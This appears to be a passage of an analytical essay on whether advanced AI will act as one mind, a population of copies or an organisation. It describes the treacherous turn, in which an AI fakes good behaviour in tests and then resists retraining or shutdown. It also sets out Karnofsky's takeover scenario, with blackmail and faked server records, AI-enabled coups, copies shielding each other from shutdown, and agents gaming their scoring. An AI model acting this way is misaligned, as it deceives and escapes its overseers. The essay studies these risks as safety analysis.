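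Even if the copies share their goals, we might not be able to predict them as one agent. Treating many processors as one agent works well for a chess program. We can ask which move is best without knowing how many processors are looking for it, because the processors exchange results easily and the program plays one move. Larger projects are harder to coordinate. The helpers in Anthropic's research system were all working on the same question, but two of them still duplicated each other's work. Human organisations often produce the opposite of the result their members all want. Anyone who predicts a group purely from its goals will expect a better strategy than the group can carry out, and may overlook the harm it could do by accident.

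### The treacherous turn

The danger that this analogy makes most vivid is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In his story, researchers test a young AI in a closed environment and find that it behaves better as it gets smarter. Encouraged by this record, they let it out. But a clever enough AI with bad goals would also behave well in the tests, because it would understand that good behaviour is how it gets out. The turn happens in stages:

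1. The AI has goals that its makers would reject.
2. It realises that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew.
3. It cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation serves its goals best.
4. Its makers take the cooperation as evidence of good goals and give it more power.
5. Once it can take what it wants and resist correction, it does so.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that an agent may trade and cooperate simply because it isn't yet powerful enough to get more by force. Its best option changes as its power grows, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

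Byrnes explains why training may not remove the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns 100 patterns of behaviour from human writing. Sixty are kind and stay kind, five are kind only until an opportunity for treachery arises, and 35 are rude or incoherent. If developers train away everything that looks bad, the 35 disappear. The share of patterns that stay kind rises from 60% to 92%, but the share that are treacherous also rises, from 5% to 8%. The ratio stays at 12 to 1 because the two groups look the same during training.

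Byrnes thinks this ratio is favourable in today's models because kindness in human writing is usually sincere. He also thinks these models generally aren't scheming. He worries that further training models to succeed by any means makes the ratio worse. A brain-like AI that never learned to imitate human writing wouldn't start with a favourable ratio.

Most of these stages don't require a single agent. A thousand separate AIs could each have bad goals, behave well while weak and pass their tests. But at the last stage, an AI that can overpower everyone by itself only has to decide to do it. If no AI is strong enough alone, many have to act at once, and each has to find out which others would join without alerting people or an AI that would report the plan. If one acts too early, it also warns the developers, who can then check the rest.

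Copies of one model might be able to take over without conspiring. If they all have the same goals and judge the right moment in the same way, they could decide separately and still act at the same time, like alarm clocks with the same setting. A takeover by many AIs requires coordinated timing, but being part of a single mind is only one way to achieve it.

The danger from a group of AIs depends partly on how alike they are. Suppose each of 100 AIs has a 1% chance of turning on its makers. If the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will turn, but almost no chance that more than half will. If the AIs are identical in this respect, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will turn and a 99% chance that none will. Independent AIs are therefore more dangerous if one could cause a catastrophe alone, for example by releasing an engineered virus, while identical AIs are more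 dangerous if a catastrophe requires most of them.

### Would a collective count as a superintelligence?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They define a superintelligence as "a mind much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about chosen outcomes.

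*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, offers a counterexample in which developers build a model about as clever, cooperative and decent as the author's able friends. One copy couldn't take over the world, so the developers can safely study it. They then run billions of copies at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies could do centuries of research within years and would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability, so the collective would meet the definition.

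The author thinks it probably wouldn't kill everyone, because the copies could take precautions. Each might run for at most 20 years of its own time, or about ten weeks of ours. Newer copies could watch older ones, and each could have slightly different filters so that they wouldn't all accept the same bad idea.

One could reply that a collective isn't a mind. The author calls this "an annoying semantic argument", since companies already run parallel copies on one problem and the boundary is blurry. That seems a fair reading of the definition, which is mostly about what the system can do. But Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also requires a system that steers persistently towards its own favourite outcome, and it isn't obvious that billions of copies would collectively have one. If the collective counts as a superintelligence, they have to show separately that it would unite around a bad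 goal. If it doesn't, something other than a superintelligence could do nearly everything they fear from one.

Several commenters instead questioned whether the collective would be safe. One noted that chatbots left to talk to each other for a long time drift into strange monologues about spirals, candles and the void, and expected a civilisation of them to go much further astray. The author suggested bringing in fresh copies that had read only the last few messages, but another commenter answered that this might just favour ideas that are good at winning over newcomers. Others expected the collective to split into warring factions, with humans as collateral damage. Byrnes added that a civilisation of human-level AIs might build something more powerful and much worse, as humans seem likely to do.

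None of these disasters requires the collective to be a single agent, so doubting that advanced AI will be one mind is not a reason to feel safe.

The author also concedes that relying on the collective would be "deeply irresponsible", and that developers would probably move on to more unified systems because those are more efficient. The author claims only that the plan isn't more than 90% likely to fail. One critic found the exercise pedantic, arguing that if someone warns that launching most of a country's nuclear weapons would kill a billion people, it is no use replying that the country could fire them all into the ocean.

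### Telling one agent from many

A system made of parts can still be one agent. A person's cortex has 100 million units, and we don't treat the person as a population, so counting parts can't settle whether an AI system is a single mind. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas reject the single-mind picture altogether, but their argument belongs with the analogies to firms and markets.

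Vinge suggested that we might one day distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Bandwidth matters, since parts that can't exchange much information will struggle to act as one. But two trading programs could exchange a million messages a second and remain rivals. How the parts behave when their interests or information differ is better evidence of whether they form a single mind.

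Researchers could offer one copy extra computing time for its own task, even though this would harm the project more than it helped the task. A copy that is part of a larger agent should refuse, while a separate agent might accept. Researchers could also tell a copy that the project would go better if that copy shut down. They could also split a team in half for a week, give each half different information and then reconnect them. If the halves are one agent, they should pool what they have learned and settle on a plan, whereas two agents may bargain or withhold information.

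Obedience could produce misleading results in all these tests. Copies that always follow instructions would put the project first because a person told them to, and so would a disciplined human team. Tests for goals that nobody assigned would be more informative. If copies with unrelated tasks and no instructions to help one another still hid each other's mistakes or protected each other from shutdown, that would be much stronger evidence that they were acting as one, particularly if they didn't do the same for other models. Some of the experiments on real copies, described later, are of this kind.

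The possibility of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to act against people, also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A unified AI planning such a turn would have good reason to look like many independent agents, because people would then trust its copies to check one another. Copies that disagree in a test may be separate agents, or they may be a single agent that has worked out the test's purpose and is faking the disagreement.

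## Advanced AI as a large population of expert copies

Byrnes treats his million copies of von Neumann as one agent only because he expects them to act together. Without that assumption, they are a very large staff of skilled workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this picture of a workforce its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024).

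### Amodei's country of geniuses

The phrase sums up a definition of "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to AGI. He has in mind a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It has every tool that a person working remotely would have, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it uses them better than the most capable people do.
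- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and work on it alone, asking questions when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together as people would, perhaps with extra training for some groups.

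Amodei based the speed on systems that already existed, estimating in 2024 that AI could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. The ability is much harder to achieve, but he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Large teams of copies now exist, though Epoch's trials suggest that current copies do some jobs brilliantly and others poorly.

Amodei doesn't think even real geniuses would transform the world overnight. Cells take time to grow, physicists can't choose between theories without data from bigger particle accelerators, and clinical trials have to follow the law. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots helps little.

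He is more optimistic about biology, where he thinks discoveries as important as CRISPR, a method for editing genes, could come at least ten times faster with many more talented researchers. His evidence is that a few people make such discoveries repeatedly, and that scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. This is better evidence that talent matters than that numbers do. If a few gifted people make most of the discoveries, every copy has to be as good as they are. The copies also have to come up with different ideas, because a million researchers with the same weights might all overlook the same clue.

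Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), uses this analogy as a warning. He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people suddenly appeared somewhere, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as we do. The adviser would want to know what the newcomers intended, whether terrorists could hire them and whether a dictator controlled them. Even if the newcomers were peaceful, they could cause mass unemployment.

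Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from complete obedience to something alien. The word "country" also suggests people who disagree with one another, some of whom would warn outsiders about a dangerous plan. We can't assume that any of 50 million copies of one model would do the same.

### Where the number of copies comes from

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies. We can estimate how many from N, the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), D, the number of tokens in its training data, and T, the length of training in seconds.

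To process one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. In training it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations, and a cluster of computers that finishes it in T seconds does 6ND/T operations per second. If the same cluster then runs the finished model, at 2N operations per token, it can produce

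(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

Suppose the developer trains on 15 trillion tokens for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster can then produce about 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for 520,000 copies that each produce 10 tokens per second. That amount of data is realistic, since Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens (cited in Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought, 2025).

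If a company builds a cluster ten times as large and uses it to train a model ten times as large on the same data in the same time, it can run better copies but no more of them, because each copy also takes ten times as much compute to run.

The formula also implies that running more copies on the same chips makes each copy slower. If a page has 500 words, Amodei's speed of a page every 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second. At that speed, the cluster can run only about 160,000 copies. To run a million at that speed, the developer would have to train on about 95 trillion tokens in the same 100 days, or use additional computers.

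In practice, the cluster would probably run fewer copies than the formula suggests:

- Chips are less efficient when they run a model. In training they process large amounts of text at once, but a copy writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. If they were a quarter as efficient as in training, the 520,000 copies would become 130,000.
- Long contexts add work. For every new token, the model has to refer back to the text in its context, and storing that context takes up memory that other copies could use.
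- Agents often read far more than they write, and the formula counts only writing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the two separately to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

But engineers can often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and a large company may own many more chips than it used for one training run.

Even if we knew the exact number of copies, we wouldn't know how many workers they could replace. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on AI's demand for electricity, suggests checking whether future systems can do a human workday's work with between a few million and a few tens of millions of tokens. Our cluster produces 450 billion tokens a day. If a workday takes 10 million tokens, the cluster does the daily work of 45,000 people, less than a tenth of the number of copies. The gap would be smaller if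 many of the tokens in each workday were text that agents reread, because chips process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

Published estimates of how many copies could run vary enormously. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) puts the number at tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks, and its publisher, Epoch AI, describes the estimate as speculative. Forethought expects that by 2030 a company could run between one million and ten billion copies that match a human brain's efficiency. The range is wide because estimates of the computation needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000. These figures suggest that the population could be very large, but they are too uncertain to show whether it would be closer to that of a city or of the whole world.

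### How copies differ from a human population

A new copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Someone who took in 10 tokens per second for 30 years would get through about 10 billion, while Qwen2.5's training data was about 1,800 times as large. Training a surgeon for ten years gives a hospital one surgeon, but Forethought points out that developers can justify spending a huge amount on training one model because every copy benefits.

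Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has emphasised that copies can also pool what they learn. The connections in one person's brain would be useless in another's, so people have to put their knowledge into words, which is slow and loses a lot. Copies with identical weights can share changes to those weights. Each copy trains on different data and computes how its weights should change, then a program averages the changes and applies the average to every copy. If 1,000 copies each train on 1,000 different books, every copy can learn from all one million books.

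During training, developers already use the experience of many copies to update the weights they all share. Deployed copies normally have fixed weights, so they have to share discoveries as text, much as people do. However, a program can send one copy's notes to a million others almost instantly.

Companies could keep updating the weights while copies work, but this would be harder if they also gave groups of copies different training, as Amodei suggests. Averaging works well when the copies have the same weights, but specialists' weights diverge. If one copy learned something false, or a saboteur taught it something harmful, the next pooled update could also pass it on to the entire workforce.

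Copies don't need wages, although their owner has to pay for chips and electricity. It makes sense to run another copy whenever its work is worth more than the computing it uses. Copies can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average US worker. The size of the population is a business decision that the owner can change every hour, for example by running 100,000 extra copies for a single afternoon, without recruiting or dismissing anybody.

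This flexibility also makes growth much easier. Epoch AI notes that companies can double their number of AI chips in a year, while the human population can't grow that fast.

### Whether numbers alone could defeat humanity

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined without being any cleverer than people. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, later joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy. He left aside the question of why AIs would attack and asked what would happen if they did, and if they cooperated with one another. His argument runs as follows:

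1. A developer trains the first AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy uses 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.
2. The copies do highly paid work, such as engineering and financial trading. The money buys more computers, and some copies find ways to run AI more cheaply, so the population grows into the billions.
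3. People use AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including in weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a good opportunity.
4. Some AIs secure computers that people can't easily shut down. They might pay or blackmail people to rent property for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers seem to be doing normal work.
5. From these bases they develop weapons and coordinate with AIs elsewhere until they can overpower everyone else.

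The first step seems to give too high an estimate for models like today's. For the token formula to give the same result at 10 tokens per second, the developer would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as in our example. A starting population of half a million copies would resemble the staff of one very large company. It could still grow, but it would have to buy or steal many more computers first, which would give people longer to notice.

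One objection is that AIs have no bodies. Karnofsky answers that we would be right to worry if hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were trying to destroy our civilisation over the internet. They could hire people, operate machines remotely and make money. Amodei similarly notes that people often carry out work for someone they have never met.

People could also turn off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, so his story depends on their finding somewhere safe. The threat of shutdown is strongest early on, while most copies are in a few large data centres whose owners know what they are running. It is much weaker once businesses everywhere depend on AI and nobody can tell which copies are hostile.

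Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an AI takeover, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from apparent calm to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because people in a civil war are on different sides, whereas almost everyone would have a reason to resist an AI takeover, although they would still have to agree that one was happening.

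A harder objection is that AIs belonging to different companies and governments could keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs all sided with one another against people. Amodei argues that this could happen because companies use similar training methods, which may make their systems go wrong in similar ways. He adds that a few hostile AIs might be able to use weapons that even a larger number of friendly ones couldn't defend against.

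But two companies' models might go wrong in similar ways, such as by learning to deceive their users, without sharing a goal or having any reason to help each other. Karnofsky makes a good case that a huge, united and hostile population would be dangerous even if each member were only as clever as a person, but he assumes that the population would be united and hostile. Amodei doubts that training inevitably produces AIs that seek power. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, some of which could be dangerous.

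### A workforce that lets a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI copies that do exactly what someone tells them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. In 1973, for example, the US attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If AI can do all these people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation, and strikes lose much of their force.

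Copying a model makes it much easier to assemble a large loyal force. Someone who wants a million loyal human soldiers has to win over a great many people, any of whom might reveal the plan. With AI, it might be enough to corrupt the training of one model and then copy it.

Forethought's report describes several ways someone could use AI to gain power. A head of state could openly insist that military AIs put the leader's orders first. An AI company's chief executive could secretly tell its AI staff to make the next model loyal to him or her, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the army eventually buys. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to design weapons, break into other people's military systems or plan a political campaign. Amodei includes AI companies among those who might misuse AI to gain power, although he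 finds this awkward to say as the head of one.

A sensible government would probably not buy an army that obeys one person, and the paper agrees that there would be pressure to make AIs follow the law. But it suggests that a war could lead to rushed decisions, and that the law may be unclear in the cases that matter. If a president and a court each claim to be acting legally, an AI soldier has to follow one of them. Someone could also lie to it about the situation, since it may know much less than a human officer would.

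Governments could reduce the risk by buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could control the whole force. But if the suppliers all use the same company's AI to design their products, that company could corrupt every one of them. A plotter also may not need the whole force. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out.

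Readers raised other objections in comments on the authors' online summary, *AI-enabled coups*. One worried that leaders who feared a coup would put their own allies in charge of AI companies, which would concentrate power further. Another argued that preventing human coups could be a mistake. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, a human takeover would be better if it prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely.

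One reply in the same discussion was that this treats the two risks as too independent. A person who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with enormous power when few people are available to control it. If the AI hands that power back, it was probably safe already, so the coup mostly replaced a future in which nobody would have taken over. Some precautions also help with both risks. For example, an audit for secret loyalty to a chief executive might also find unintended goals.

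A workforce that always obeys its owner is ideal for a coup, so another reader suggested training AIs with values of their own, so that they would refuse to help, and never building a version that simply obeys. This would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse. But others worried that people might be unable to change those values if they turned out to be bad, since AIs that refuse orders they think are wrong might also refuse to be retrained or shut down.

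## Advanced AI as a firm, a market or a society

Many AIs could be organised as a workforce of copies that all do the same kind of work, or they could do different kinds of work. People who favour the organisation analogy expect advanced AI to work much like a hospital or a city. A hospital combines surgeons, nurses and accountants, none of whom could run it alone, and a city feeds millions of people although nobody plans all their meals.

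### Drexler's services

The nanotechnology researcher K. Eric Drexler gave an early and detailed version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI could learn to do everything people can do without anyone building a single agent that does it all. A growing collection of services would do the work instead, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

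Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe. A translation system might contain more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has, because that knowledge helps it translate well, and yet do nothing except translate. Drexler expects developers who optimise it for quality and speed to remove whatever doesn't help with that job, leaving no spare computation for anything like planning to take over the world.

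I. J. Good imagined a machine that would redesign itself. In Drexler's model, by contrast, improvement happens in the research process, where some systems propose designs, others test them, and people decide what to release. A finished product, such as a translator, doesn't contain the tools that produced it, so engineers can test a product that stays the same. They can also use several systems to produce competing designs and another to look for faults. This checking works only if the systems differ enough to catch one another's mistakes.

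Drexler acknowledges that this world would have risks. Criminals could use the services, some services would be addictive or misleading, and connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone having planned it. He expects somebody to build general agents unless others prevent it, but by then people would have very capable services to help contain them.

### Why users may prefer agents

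The main objection is that people will want agents anyway. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares agents with "tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to act on it. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to reach the destination. If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, the human contribution shrank, and around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

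Branwen adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which problems to spend time on. An agent can always serve as a tool by declining to act, so in principle it should never do worse than one. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it applies only to how well the agent does its task, not to safety.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Drexler's services would be hard to make safe if each were very powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if each were weak. Some tasks don't divide well. To write his essay, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. A service that managed all the others on long projects would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might be the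 kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one. It may then merge its narrow systems into one and instruct that system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

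Drexler responds to this kind of pressure by separating tactics from strategy. Missile defence and rapid trading require speed, so people will hand them over to AI. For long-term strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. US nuclear strategy provides for immediate retaliation, but people planned and revised it over decades. Leaders can therefore keep their authority with little disadvantage, and Drexler expects them to want to.

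This answer works well for a decision such as whether to buy another company. It is weaker where a firm's direction comes from very many small choices about prices, suppliers and products. If agents make a million of these choices for every one that reaches the chief executive, she may have little influence even with full formal authority. A person who picks from a list also depends on whoever wrote it, and a summary can leave out the most important drawback.

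Branwen and Ngo were right about what customers would buy, since AI companies now sell agents. General-purpose models have also weakened Drexler's argument that putting every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated, because the same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But people often give agents bounded jobs, much as Drexler recommended. In Anthropic's research system, the helpers have narrow briefs and resemble services, while the lead agent that plans and assigns the work is a small version of Ngo's manager.

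### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In Drexler's account, developers build AI services deliberately. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what might happen if companies connect their agents for ordinary business reasons. It suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do the full range of human tasks although none of them is general alone. No developer would have built the whole network, so nobody would have tested it.

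They expect agents to specialise because agents have different tools and training, and because scaffolding that suits one field can make an agent worse at others. Cost also encourages specialisation, since the best model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. A network of specialised agents needs routing, which means sending each task to a suitable agent, or splitting it up if no agent can do it alone. Agents from different companies also need shared protocols, such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, to find and use each other's skills.

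Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report that four agents produce:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to gather information.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using the figures and the news.
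5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The group can produce a financial analysis, which no member could do alone. This is a modest achievement by 2026 standards, since one agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could do the whole job. The four agents differ more in what they can access than in how well they think. A patchwork is more likely to last where owners won't share access. A bank won't give its customer records to a rival's agent, however capable, but it may let its own agent answer certain questions.

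The example also shows how a group can go wrong. Suppose C mistakes nine months of revenue for a full year's. From that figure, D will correctly calculate a fall of about a quarter, and A may find news from B that seems to explain it. The report will be clear and consistent but wrong, even though only C made a mistake.

Would a network of specialists really do better than one general model? Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that it would. A single model has to compromise between tasks that pull its weights in different directions, whereas each specialist can settle on what is best for its own task. Leaving out constants, they estimate the errors as

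single model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

where N is the number of training examples, D measures the complexity of the whole range of tasks, and d measures the complexity of the hardest single task. To take invented numbers, let K be 10, D be 20 and d be 5. With a million examples, the single model's error is 0.50 and the specialists' is 0.63, so the specialists do worse. With a billion examples, the errors are 0.35 and 0.16, and the specialists are well ahead.

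The proof assumes that tasks separate cleanly, that the router almost always picks the right specialist, and that the single model can't learn how the tasks divide and organise itself accordingly. Large models seem able to do this to a considerable extent, since the same weights can handle law, biology and chip design. So the formulas describe the conditions under which specialists would outperform a single model, but they don't show that real tasks meet those conditions.

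A patchwork AGI might form without any launch or announcement, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to look for. The most important is that a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. Researchers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for what Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. If the change were gradual, the trend would matter more than any threshold, but a better coordinating agent might also bring it about suddenly.

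The main sign is useful if researchers test the individual agents fairly, giving each one the same tools and computing budget as the group. Otherwise, the group may seem more capable only because it has more resources. Heavy traffic is weaker evidence, because a popular payment service would also attract it. In either case, researchers would need records from many competing companies, which have little reason to share them.

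### Is intelligence social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the much broader claim that all intelligence depends on interaction between different perspectives, and that the idea of AI as one giant mind is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Their case combines a claim about history, a finding about today's models and a prediction, and readers can accept one without the others.

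The historical claim is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

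Much of human capability clearly depends on society, as nobody invents algebra, medicine and metalworking alone. But chimpanzees also live in groups and have never developed writing, so individual brains must matter too. People also depend on society partly because the brain has limits that AI doesn't share, such as its fixed size and short life. We may therefore learn little about what AI will need from how humans got around those limits.

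Evans and colleagues report that some of today's models that write out their reasoning before they answer produce something like a debate between several viewpoints, and that encouraging the debate makes them more accurate. Even taken at face value, this finding is compatible with a single mind, because a person who argues with themselves is still one person. The comparison of one agent with many covers how far such a debate involves separate agents.

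One prediction is that AI will grow "like a city", with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. Agents would copy themselves, hand out parts of a problem and combine the results. Large agent teams already do some of this. But the team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic used for a mathematical proof had one lead, one model and one owner, so it looked more like a tightly run company than a city.

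The prediction is also hard to test, because so many outcomes could fit it. If copies of one company's model did most of the world's intellectual work, one observer might call them a society of billions and another might call them a single AI. A more testable prediction would be that mixed groups of agents from different developers will outperform equally expensive groups of copies of one model. It would be wrong if the best results kept coming from one model with a central coordinator.

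Evans and colleagues worry that people who expect a single mind will make policies to guard against a technology that may never exist. Such policies would be a waste if the chance of a single mind were negligible, but Evans and colleagues don't show that it is. Their evidence comes from human societies and language models, so it has little bearing on the brain-like system that Steven Byrnes expects.

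### Firms that copy themselves

A company is a more specific comparison than a city, because it usually has an owner, managers and a purpose. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. He is only 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned. The company could also copy a team that worked especially well and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could even copy the entire firm, which human companies can't do because their culture and skills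 are in the heads of their staff.

Patel thinks that firms will become much larger, but that one giant firm taking over the economy isn't inevitable. The argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that firms exist because arranging everything through a market, for example by rehiring staff every morning, is costly. If AI makes coordination inside a firm much cheaper, firms should grow. But a firm also needs an outside measure of whether its plans are good, which profits and losses provide. Without such a measure, a company that had absorbed all its customers and rivals might go on carrying out a bad plan very efficiently.

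Patel writes that such a firm would look like "a unified intelligence" from the outside. Drexler's services are useful partly because they can disagree with one another, whereas Patel's managers all come from the same AI and share one vision. Both are organisations, so we can't tell just from knowing that advanced AI will be "like a firm" whether anyone inside it would object to a terrible plan.

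Economists call the risk that someone hired to do a job will pursue their own interests instead of the employer's a "principal-agent problem". Patel thinks copies would not have this problem with one another. That is too optimistic if agents exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, as some current ones do, because a copy could then score well with its manager without doing the job. He does expect the problem to get worse at the top of the company, where AI managers would know everything about the business and human shareholders would know almost nothing.

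A firm's decisions can also differ from what its members think. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea of a group agent, a group that has beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. Suppose a company will launch a drug only if it is both safe and effective, and three agents judge it as follows:

| | Safe? | Effective? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
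| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company will reject the drug if the agents vote directly on the launch, but it will launch the drug if they vote separately on safety and effectiveness, even though two of the three oppose the launch. None of the agents has changed its mind or behaved badly. To predict what the company will do, we have to know its voting procedure as well as its members' opinions.

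### Can people govern superhuman organisations?

Large companies do things that no person could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner. Governments still make them pay taxes, publish accounts and recall faulty products. But companies also hide problems, pollute, and lobby against the rules meant to restrain them. So they are evidence that people can partly control a superhuman organisation, and the important question is whether the same methods would work on an automated one.

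Much of that control depends on people inside and around the firm. Employees may refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and if enough of them leave, the work stops. Copies of a model might do none of this unless their developers trained them to. Regulators also benefit from managers thinking no faster than they do. If a firm's agents worked at 50 times human speed, a board that met every three months would have more than 12 years of work to review at each meeting. Evans and colleagues give the example of the US financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude. They propose that government AIs check private ones.

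Automated trading offers a small preview. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because a firm that trades so fast can't have many people checking its decisions, and people then struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. Regulators fined Knight Capital, but only after the money was lost. The record of human firms is therefore reassuring only about organisations that still need people and move at a speed people can follow.

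### Harm when no agent misbehaves

The single-mind analogy draws attention to the danger of an AI with bad goals, while the organisation analogy highlights the danger that agents can cause harm together even when each one behaves acceptably.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way, like two programmers who overwrite each other's files. In conflict, agents have different goals. Two agents may each serve their owner perfectly and still conflict because both owners want the same piece of land. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

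Even simple rules can interact badly. Suppose one bookseller's agent always charges 30% more than a rival, because its customers trust it more, and the rival's agent always charges 1% less than the first. Either rule would be reasonable in a market with many other sellers. With only these two, prices rise by almost 29% each time both agents update them, so a $20 book will cost more than $3,000 after 20 rounds. Testing either agent alone against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

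Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. They add that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network, and that harmless parts can combine into a system with dangerous abilities or goals. *Worse Together* reports experiments that support their general point. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent, although the stakes were only things like food orders.

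Humans cause these problems too. Traders cause crashes and companies fix prices. Societies have found partial remedies, including competition law and automatic pauses in trading, and some of these should work for AI agents too. But remedies that rely on people noticing a problem will work less well if agents act in seconds, or if millions of copies respond to the same event in the same way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI plotting to take it. Today, economies and governments broadly give people what they want, partly because people can vote, strike and boycott. The paper puts more weight on the fact that these systems need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.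 Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because the buyer can earn money by doing useful work.

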